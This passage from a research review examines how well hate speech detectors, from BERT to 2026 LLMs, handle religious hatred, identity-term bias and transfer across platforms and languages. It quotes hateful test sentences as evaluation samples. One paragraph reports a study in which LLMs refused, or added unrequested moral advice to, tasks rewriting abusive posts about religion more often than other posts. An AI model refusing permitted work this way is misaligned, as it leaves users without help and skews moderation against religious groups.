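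| Hateful: "Muslims are scum" | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Hateful: "Muslim lives do not matter" | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Hateful: "I want to k i l l all Muslims" | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Harmless: "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless: "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
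| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective API and the BERT models mostly failed on negated hate and on counter-speech, in which people quote or mention hatred to oppose it. A platform that used them to delete posts would have removed many posts defending Muslims. SiftNinja did well on these tests only because it flagged very little. Overall, the BERT models classified 63% and 60% of the sentences correctly, while flagging every sentence would have been correct 69% of the time. The same two models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.7 on test sets drawn from their own training collections, and those scores did not reveal these failures.

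*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten more languages, with 36,582 sentences. Experts adapted the sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose seven groups for each language. The only religious groups are Muslims, in Dutch, French, Hindi, Italian and Mandarin, and Jews, in Arabic, German, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. No language includes both, so the tests cannot show whether a detector finds antisemitism better or worse than anti-Muslim hatred in the same language.

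The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual encoder model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. It had the same weaknesses as the English models. Its accuracy ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin on negated hate, and from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish on counter-speech that quotes hatred. In Spanish, its macro-F1 was 0.85 on held-out tweets but 0.70 on the functional tests.

### Recent models on the same sentences

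LLMs released in 2026 do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on the English HateCheck in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy was between 0.953 and 0.966, compared with 0.69 calculated from the 2020 figures for Perspective API.

A balanced accuracy of 0.953 means that a model got at least 90.6% of the harmless sentences right. Even if all its errors on harmless sentences were on negated hate and counter-speech, it would still have classified about three-quarters of those correctly. Negation and quotation, at least in short, clear sentences, are therefore less of an obstacle than they were for the models of 2020.

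Wang and Song also looked for bias between groups. They used the 325 hateful templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups, and compared the share of sentences each model missed for one group with its average for the other six. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. No model had a clear gap for Muslims. Hy4's explanations often described an attack on women as personal dislike, although it treated the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap for women.

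All four models failed on the same sentences 9.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals. HateCheck labels sentences such as "You make me sick" as not hateful because they attack no group, but the models labeled them as hateful. These errors reflect the models' broader definition of hate speech more than a misreading of the text.

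The high scores on HateCheck may overstate how well LLMs work on ordinary posts. Its sentences have been public for years, so the LLMs may have seen them in training. The sentences are also much clearer than many real posts. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), an analysis of online hate in Singapore, tested eight LLMs on 211 real comments chosen because they were potentially hateful and hard to judge. The best agreement with human labels was a kappa of about 0.42, whereas a balanced accuracy of 0.96 on HateCheck corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9.

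*HateCheck* warns that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness. Many studies do not look for such weaknesses. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. According to that summary, only 35.7% of the studies fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a fairness evaluation. The percentages describe what researchers reported, so they are not evidence that the other detectors were biased, but readers of those studies cannot tell whether they were.

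### A random day on Twitter

HateDay tests detectors on the mix of posts that people actually write. Tonneau and colleagues drew random samples of 20,000 tweets from all of the roughly 375 million sent in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew one sample for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and one for each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them.

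The share of tweets that were hateful ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Religious hatred, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, or about 0.7% of all Indian tweets. It was less prominent elsewhere, and the Kenyan sample contained none. The annotators also counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and these made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample.

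The team tested Perspective API, publicly available encoder models and two LLMs. They measured average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Its mean across all the detectors was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table gives Perspective API's results for some of the samples.

| Sample | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
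|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| United States | 58.9% | 12.3% |

Part of the difference comes from the base rate. A detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is about 70% on HateCheck but 0.7% on the random tweets. The 87.2% score on HateCheck is therefore less impressive than it looks. The 9.4% score on random tweets is much better than chance, but still poor for anyone who has to act on the flagged posts. No detector had both precision and recall above 50% on any sample, and the best F1 was 0.47, for India.

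Many of the false positives were offensive tweets that attacked no group. These made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Some neutral tweets also scored highly because they mentioned hatred. One was a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

Detectors missed political hatred disproportionately often, partly because few academic datasets cover it. Some of these misses reflect a difference in definition, since many detectors were trained on labels that do not treat political groups as protected. In 10 of the 12 samples, religious hatred made up a smaller share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets, so the overall scores may understate how well the detectors found it. The team did not report a separate score for religious hatred.

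Scores were also higher where the groups attacked in academic datasets resembled those attacked in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no significant difference. With only 12 samples, this evidence is suggestive at best, and India's high score may partly reflect its higher base rate. All the scores are imprecise because hateful tweets were rare, with only 31 in the Kenyan sample.

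The two LLMs were small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, and the team tried only one prompt. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well the LLMs of 2026 would do. High HateCheck scores are not enough to establish that newer LLMs would be precise on ordinary posts, because precision also depends on the share of posts that are hateful, which was only 0.4% in the random English tweets.

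### How much would people have to review?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the public detectors they tested make too many errors to remove posts automatically. They therefore calculated what share of hateful tweets moderators would catch by reviewing the highest-scoring tweets instead. Reviewing 1% of all tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples. To catch more than 80%, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets.

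For English, 10% came to 5.1 million tweets a day. If those contained 80% of the hateful tweets, only about one in 31 of the tweets moderators read would be hateful. At 1,000 tweets per person per day, reading them would take 5,100 moderators for English alone. Platforms could probably manage with fewer, because they have private detectors, user reports and information about each account and conversation.

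## Why do detectors flag harmless posts that mention a religion?

Detectors flag some harmless posts mainly because the posts name a religious group. Words such as "Muslim", "Jew" and "Sikh" are identity terms, which name a group without being hateful themselves. If most of the training posts that contain "Muslim" are abusive, a detector learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

### How a name gains a weight

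The invented logistic regression classifier described earlier has a bias of −2.0 and gives "Muslims" a weight of 0.9. A post with none of its weighted words scores 0.12, and adding "Muslims" raises the score to 0.25, well below a threshold of 0.5. The name alone therefore doesn't get a post flagged, but it can push the score past the threshold when another word also raises it. If "bombing" has a weight of 1.2, "Teachers condemn the bombing" scores 0.31 and "Muslims condemn the bombing" scores 0.52, so the classifier flags only the second.

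The weight may describe the training data accurately. Under the log-ratio formula used for lexicons, a weight of 0.9 means that a word is about two and a half times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones. The weight becomes misleading when the detector is used on posts with a different mix, such as the mostly positive tweets about Islam after the Paris attacks of 2015. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) gives three possible causes of a skewed mix: who posts on a site, the biases of the people who label the posts, and how researchers choose posts to label.

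### Names and topics in the training data

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people away. The last column below is an estimate that assumes 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the test set. It is rough because the published percentages are rounded.

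| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| islam | 0.1% | 0.08% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

Comments with "muslim" were about twice as likely to be toxic as the average comment, while "atheist" was no warning sign at all.

Keyword searches can produce far stronger associations. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets, including Warner and Hirschberg's collection on antisemitism. Only 14.3% of the texts in that collection were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive texts. If each mention was in a separate text, the word appeared in about 42% of the abusive texts and 1.7% of the others. That gives a log-ratio weight of 3.2, higher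 than the 2.6 that the invented classifier gives "vermin". In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic personal names such as Nahid also correlated strongly with abuse, so a detector trained on those posts could rate a post as more abusive because it names a person.

Classifiers can learn to treat topics as signs of abuse in the same way. Many of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset are about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a simple and fast classifier, on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. This means it flagged at least 68% of the harmless tweets, and at most 7% of the tweets it flagged were abusive.

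The researchers also removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse from the original dataset. The classifier's macro-F1 on that dataset fell from 0.805 to 0.747, so part of its original score had come from those words. Unrelated topic words probably contributed more than this drop shows, since the researchers checked only the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse.

### Measuring the gap between groups

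The simplest measure of this bias is the difference between groups' false positive rates. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 harmless posts about each of three groups, and a detector flags 120 of those about Muslims, 90 about Jews and 30 about Christians. The rates are 12%, 9% and 3%, so the gap between Muslims and Christians is 9 percentage points. At these rates, on a site with 50,000 harmless posts a month about each group, the detector would wrongly flag 6,000 posts a month about Muslims and 1,500 about Christians.

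Dixon and colleagues combine the gaps for many terms into one number:

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|.

In the example, the overall rate is 8%, so the result is 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 points. A result of 0 means all the groups have the same rate, which could still be high. The sum also grows with the number of terms, so results are comparable only between detectors tested on the same list.

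This bias may not show up at all in ROC AUC. Dixon and colleagues give a made-up example in which a detector scores all posts containing "short" too high, whether they are toxic or not. It still ranks toxic "short" posts above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.93, the same as for posts containing "tall" or "average". When the three sets are pooled, the AUC drops to 0.79 because harmless "short" posts outrank toxic posts from the other sets. The researchers therefore mix each group's posts with an equal number from the whole collection before calculating the group's AUC. This "pinned" AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

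Comparing a detector's error rates across religious groups on real posts can be misleading. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that such comparisons assume that the human labels are right and that posts about each group are equally hard to classify. If harmless posts about Muslims quote hatred more often than those about Christians, a detector could have a higher false positive rate for posts about Muslims even if it doesn't react to the group's name. Swap tests avoid this problem by changing only the group named in a sentence.

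Wang and Song show how much difference this can make. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On sentences that were identical for all seven groups, its false positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 points above the average for the others. Most of its errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Those errors would still affect people who use the words about themselves, but they need a different remedy.

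### Dialect as a parallel

The best-known study of a similar bias outside religion is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined African American English. The researchers estimated the dialect of tweets in Davidson and colleagues' and Founta and colleagues' datasets from the words they contained. Annotators had more often labelled tweets in African American English "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35). The researchers then trained a neural network on each dataset and measured how often it wrongly gave each label to held-out tweets.

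| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | +37.3 points |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% | −3.0 points |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% | +21.5 points |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% | +0.9 points |

The large gaps are for offensive and abusive language. The gaps for hate speech are small, and one is in the opposite direction, so these results are better evidence of bias in toxicity filters than in hate speech detectors.

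Other tests also support the broader finding. The network trained on Davidson and colleagues' data was 1.5 times as likely to label a Black author's tweet offensive as a white author's, in a test on tweets by people who had reported their race. Sap and colleagues found the same bias in Waseem and Hovy's dataset and in Perspective API, and Wang and Song cite a separate 2019 study by Davidson and others that also found it.

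Annotators rated fewer tweets in African American English as potentially offensive when they were told the dialect or asked to consider the author's likely race. In an experiment on 1,351 tweets, annotators without this information or prompt said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share was 33.1% among annotators told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race. The lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones, since some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

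Religious communities also use words that outsiders may misread. For example, some Muslims use "jihad" to mean a personal moral struggle, and an annotator who knows only the military meaning could label a post that uses it this way as a threat. Sap and colleagues did not test religious language, so their work doesn't show how large any such effect is.

### Jews and Muslims in five commercial services

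Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table gives pinned AUC on two datasets, Civil Comments (long comments written by people) and ToxiGen (machine-generated text that is mostly implicit).

| Service | Civil Comments: Jews | Civil Comments: Muslims | Civil Comments: women | ToxiGen: Jews | ToxiGen: Muslims | ToxiGen: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
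| Amazon | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Microsoft | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Perspective API | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Every service did worse on posts about Jews and Muslims than on posts about women, except OpenAI's service on ToxiGen. Results for Jews and Muslims differed little. On ToxiGen, Google's service did no better than guessing for either group. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jews, and since only 200 of the 400 were toxic, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

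A detector can also have a low false positive rate and still perform badly. Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. On other data, it was still too sensitive to identity terms. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by LLMs and found that Perspective API correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. The harmless texts that detectors flagged included one saying that gay people were awesome.

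### What the remedies gain and lose

The simplest remedy is to add harmless examples to the training data. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the identity terms most over-represented in toxic comments. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share down to the average for comments of similar length. They accounted for length because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the result on 77,000 sentences, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything".

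| Training data | False positive equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 0.960 |
| With 4,620 random passages | 77.72 | 0.957 |
| With 4,620 balancing passages | 52.94 | 0.959 |

The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the balancing passages. With 51 terms, the gaps for one model cannot add up to more than 51, so the totals probably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. That is a useful improvement from adding less than 4% to the training data, but most of the bias remained. Performance on ordinary comments barely fell.

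Developers can also copy each training post that names a group and replace the name with another group's, a method called counterfactual augmentation. This gives the names equal weights, but the weights can all still be too high. If half of the hateful posts name a group and a tenth of the harmless ones do, each name will still be five times as common in hateful posts after the swaps, with a log-ratio weight of 1.6. Developers would also need to add harmless posts that name the groups. Some swaps also change a post's meaning. "Jews control the banks" repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, but the same sentence about Sikhs does not, so the copied label may be wrong.

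A third approach changes the training objective. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, estimated the importance of an identity term by hiding it and measuring how far the hate score fell. They averaged the result over different neighbouring words, to separate the effect of the term from that of the phrase around it. They then added a penalty to BERT's loss:

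total loss = classification loss + α × sum of (importance of each identity term)².

If "Muslims" has an importance of 0.9 and α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.081. Reducing the importance to 0.3 cuts the penalty to 0.009, so training pushes the importance towards zero. The model can still learn that "Muslims" next to "vermin" is hateful.

The researchers compared this penalty with deleting 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "jew" and "islam", from the posts. They trained the models on the Gab Hate Corpus and measured false positives on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those terms. They assumed the articles were harmless apart from quotations. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later repeated most of the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*.

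| Method | Original: F1 on Gab | Original: news articles flagged | Repeat: F1 on Gab | Repeat: news articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 22% | 0.60 | 30% |
| Identity terms deleted | 0.63 | 10% | 0.58 | 16% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 17% | 0.64 | 25% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 0.67 | 10% | not reported | not reported |

Deletion greatly reduced false positives in both studies, but in the original study it lowered recall on Gab from 67% to 60% because the text no longer showed who was under attack. The stronger penalty reduced false positives by the same amount and kept recall at 69%, although precision fell from 70% to 64%. The weaker penalty had a smaller benefit for news articles, and its gain in F1 was within the variation between training runs.

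After the weaker penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the model's ranking of important words, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose. The results on Stormfront are less convincing. In the original, the stronger penalty cut the share of news articles flagged from 7.7% to 4.6%, but in the repeat the share rose from 8.1% to 9.1%.

All of these methods require the developer to identify which words name groups, and all except counterfactual swaps between unlisted names require a list of identity terms. A developer who lists "Muslim" but forgets "Ahmadi" may leave the bias against Ahmadis unchanged.

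### Do LLMs still react to the name?

LLMs react much less to a group's name, at least in simple sentences. When Fasching and Lelkes tested friendly sentences without slurs, most of the seven systems gave them an average hate score below 0.02, while Perspective API and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. In Wang and Song's swap test, the four LLMs from 2026 showed few differences in false positives between groups, but the test had only 96 harmless templates and could have missed small differences.

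Longer texts are harder for detectors to classify. In Halevy and colleagues' test on campus news, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless articles. The test included no articles on other subjects for comparison, so mentions of religion may not have caused the errors.

Detectors also miss attacks on some groups more often than on others, and this error has proved more persistent than flagging harmless posts. In Wang and Song's test, changing the group named in a hateful sentence changed the verdict for 10.5% of templates with Hy4 Preview, 6.2% with DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Most of these changes came from the missed attacks on women described earlier. The sentences never name Jews, so the test cannot show whether the models miss antisemitism more often.

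Giving a detector a written definition of hate speech can widen such gaps between groups. HateCheck's definition lists religion and national origin as protected characteristics, but not immigration status. When Wang and Song added this definition to the prompt, Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points, and its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. A policy that protects "religion" without mentioning atheists or converts might have a similar effect.

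*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets. The models had to identify which of nine characteristics, including race and religion, each text attacked. Small fine-tuned models did well overall but did better on some characteristics than others, and the models were consistently weaker on texts that attacked more than one. The researchers labelled attacks on Jews as both racial and religious, so a model that recognised an antisemitic text but answered only "religion" would be partly wrong. A low score on such texts therefore does not necessarily mean that the model missed the hatred.

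LLMs may also refuse to process posts about some groups more often than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine LLMs to rewrite abusive posts politely and counted how often they refused or added moral advice. The share of posts about religion was 1.49 times as high among these responses as in the original data, while the share about gender and sex was 0.81 times as high. These ratios may differ when LLMs classify posts instead of rewriting them. If they are similar, a platform that treats every refusal as "not hateful" would miss attacks on religious groups more often than attacks on women.

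## Do detectors carry over to other platforms, languages and later years?

Developers seldom have labelled posts from the platform, language and period in which they want to use a detector. A group that monitors antisemitism in German Telegram channels in 2026 might have only English tweets from 2019 to 2023 to train on. Detectors usually become less accurate when used on such different posts, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to so much that the detector scores worse than one that gives every post the same label. The loss is hard to explain because several things change at once, and most studies measure only their combined effect.

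### What changes when a detector moves

New posts may use different words from those in the training data. A classifier that learned "vermin" and "invaders" from tweets has no weight for the slang of another forum. The posts may also attack different people. Training data on abuse of Muslims contains few claims that a secret group controls the banks, so a model trained on it may miss this form of antisemitism even in the same language and on the same site.

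The people who labelled the new posts may have followed different rules, and this alone can lower a detector's score. Aldreabi and Blackburn's annotators called 1,022 of 2,000 Reddit comments Islamophobic under a broad definition and 520 under a narrow one. If all 520 are among the 1,022, a program that reproduced the narrow labels perfectly would find only 51% of the comments that count under the broad definition, so its F1 would be 0.67.

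The share of hateful posts changes too, especially between platforms. In HateXplain, the majority label was "hateful" for 47% of Gab posts and 8% of Twitter posts. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% on both platforms would have a precision of 93% on Gab and 58% on Twitter.

A 2019 study by Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck tested detectors across four English collections of offensive posts. Macro-F1 fell by between 2 and 30 percentage points, according to *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A year after the 2019 study, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attributed such losses to differences in topic and in what counts as offensive. A 2021 review by Yin and Zubiaga found that most studies had reported the loss but few had examined whether it could be repaired.

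### Six moves between English collections

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested repairs on three collections: Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HateXplain, and HatEval, a set of tweets labelled for hatred of women and immigrants. They trained BERT on one collection and tested it on another, which gives six possible moves. They then adapted BERT to the new collection as follows:

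1. Ask an LLM, Llama 3 8B, whether each unlabelled post in the new collection is hate speech, using ten different wordings, and average the probabilities it gives.
2. Keep the posts for which one answer has an average probability of at least 0.85.
3. Fine-tune BERT on those posts, with the LLM's answers as labels.
4. Add human labels in batches of 200, up to 2,000, and retrain after each batch. Human labels replace the LLM's where both exist.

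The table shows ROC AUC on the new collection.

| Trained on → tested on | BERT, not adapted | Llama used directly | BERT with Llama's labels | BERT with 2,000 human labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 0.871 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
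| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.899 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.865 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

Without adaptation, BERT ranked a random hateful post above a random harmless one only about two times in three. Most of the improvement came from Llama's labels, which require no human work on the new collection. Training BERT on its own confident predictions instead lowered the mean score to 0.647, because the model was learning from its own mistakes.

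Using Llama directly gives a slightly higher mean than using BERT trained on Llama's labels. An operator might still train BERT because a small encoder model costs much less to run on each post than an LLM.

Adding Llama's labels to human labels helped most when there were few human labels. With 200 randomly chosen human labels, Llama's labels raised BERT's mean AUC from 0.765 to 0.865. With 2,000, they raised it from 0.891 to 0.899. Depending on the move, BERT needed between 200 and 800 human labels to beat the best result achieved without them.

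The final mean of 0.914 is somewhat too high because Shubeli and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which posts people should label and, for each move, reported the result of whichever rule did best on the test set. The best single rule averaged 0.906. Choosing posts on which BERT and Llama disagreed found more of Llama's mistakes than choosing at random (40% of the chosen posts against 26%), but it did not consistently produce a better detector.

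Llama's labels were also much worse on some collections than on others. Among the posts it labelled with high confidence, its label differed from the human one on 7% in Davidson and colleagues' collection, 24% in HatEval and 35% in HateXplain. A detector trained on an LLM's labels learns the LLM's definition of hate speech, and Llama's seems to be broader than the one HateXplain's annotators used, since 99% of these errors on HateXplain were false positives.

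The scores on Davidson and colleagues' tweets are high partly because Shubeli and colleagues made the task easier. They counted an "offensive" tweet as hateful if at least one annotator had called it hate speech, and dropped the other offensive tweets. The detector therefore had to separate a group of mostly offensive tweets from a group of inoffensive ones.

Adapting BERT with 2,000 human labels from HatEval's training data failed on HatEval's official test set. Adapted BERT reached AUCs of only 0.657 and 0.683, compared with 0.763 for Llama. The main results use a test set drawn from HatEval's training data, but posts containing certain hashtags and terms are labelled hateful at different rates in the official training and test data. Adaptation therefore worked when the labelled posts closely resembled the test posts, which a platform whose posts change cannot count on.

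None of the three collections is specific to religion. HateXplain contains many attacks on Muslims and Jews, but Shubeli and colleagues give no separate score for them. Their results are evidence about religious hatred only if detectors lose and regain accuracy on it much as they do on other hate speech.

### Training on many collections at once

Developers can train a detector on many collections, rather than adapt it to each new one, so that a new collection is more likely to resemble its training data. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) turned 36 English datasets into about 650,000 questions and answers and used them to fine-tune Qwen3, an LLM with 4 billion parameters. They called the result HIPPO. The questions cover 61 tasks, such as deciding whether a post is hateful, naming the group it attacks and writing a reply to it.

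To test the model on unfamiliar data, the team trained nine more versions, each without the training posts from one of nine test datasets. The table gives macro-F1 for the main detection task in six of the datasets and the average score over all 17 test tasks.

| Task | Qwen3, no extra training | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language (OffensEval) | 0.808 | 0.888 | 0.928 |
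| Misogyny (AMI) | 0.598 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 0.667 | 0.760 | 0.837 |
| Hateful or offensive (HASOC) | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.767 |
| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 0.468 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| Hatred of women and immigrants (HatEval) | 0.581 | 0.525 | 0.568 |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.504 | 0.564 | 0.703 |

Training on other people's datasets improved performance on 11 of the 17 tasks. On average it gave 30% of the gain that came from training on all the data, and on HateXplain it gave 59%. The average is low partly because some tasks use fine-grained categories that no other dataset has. Several failures were in identifying whether abuse has a specific target, a distinction the datasets define differently.

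HatEval is again the exception. Even after training on HatEval's own training posts, the model did slightly worse than Qwen3 with no extra training. This would be expected if the training and test labels follow different patterns.

HIPPO's training data include Ramponi and colleagues' English tweets about Christians, Muslims and Jews, but Edman and colleagues did not test the model on them, so it is unclear from the results whether joint training helps with religious hatred in particular. After the full English training, the model classified posts in other languages less accurately than the original Qwen3. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset classified them about as accurately as the original. On the translated HateCheck sentences, the fully trained model did worst in Arabic and Hindi and was particularly poor at recognising slurs, which differ from one language to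 another.

### How much of the loss comes from language?

If a detector is less accurate on an Arabic dataset than on an English one, the cause could be the language or other differences between the datasets. Ren and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training multilingual BERT on OLID, an English dataset of offensive posts, and testing it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. They treated the fall in accuracy between OLID and MLMA's English posts as the effect of changing datasets, and any further fall on the French or Arabic posts as the effect of language.

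| Test posts | Share offensive | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 if every post is called offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, English | about a third | 0.795 | – |
| MLMA, English | 88% | 0.431 | 0.47 |
| MLMA, French | 80% | 0.366 | 0.44 |
| MLMA, Arabic | 73% | 0.254 | 0.42 |

By this method, changing datasets reduced performance by 0.364, and changing language reduced it by another 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences between datasets matter much more than language. They point out that MLMA was collected by searching for words about identity, so it contains a lot of indirect discrimination without swearing, whereas OLID's labels emphasise direct insults.

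The subtraction is misleading, however, because macro-F1 also depends on the share of offensive posts. On OLID, the classifier found 67.9% of the offensive posts, and its macro-F1 implies a false positive rate of about 10%. With the same two rates on MLMA's English posts, it would have scored about 0.61. Half of the "dataset effect" may therefore come from MLMA's higher share of offensive posts.

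The effect of language is probably larger than it looks. If the false positive rate stayed at 10%, the English score of 0.431 means that the classifier found about 41% of MLMA's offensive English posts. With the same rates in every language, it would have scored about 0.50 in French and 0.54 in Arabic, because those collections are more balanced. It actually scored 0.13 lower in French and 0.29 lower in Arabic. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that language was a serious obstacle in Arabic. The classifier probably flagged very few Arabic posts, since its score was close to the 0.21 that a program would get by never flagging anything.

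Further training on only 500 labelled posts in the target language greatly improved the classifier in Arabic and French, raising macro-F1 to 0.684 and 0.608. In English it reached only 0.510, little better than labelling every post offensive. The classifier also lost much of its earlier performance on OLID, where its score fell from 0.795 to 0.655 after the Arabic posts and to 0.435 after the English ones. Mixing OLID posts into the new training data and using more MLMA posts kept the OLID score above 0.75, with similar gains in French and Arabic. A platform that adapts a detector to a new language should therefore keep some of the old posts in the training data.

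The evidence so far concerns offensive language. For religious hatred, the clearest evidence comes from Ramponi and colleagues, who used the same labelling scheme, platform and period for English and Italian. Training their multilingual encoder model on English instead of Italian lowered its macro-F1 on Italian by only 0.04, and training it on Italian instead of English lowered its macro-F1 on English by only 0.02. However, both languages are European, and the model wasn't accurate in either.

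### Fourteen languages

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) compared many more pairs of languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on hate speech data in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. They used up to about 9,000 training posts per language, about half of them hateful. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the pairs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score after training on the tested language |
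|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | Persian | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Indonesian | Malay | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| English | French | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Arabic | Urdu | 0.70 | 0.85 |
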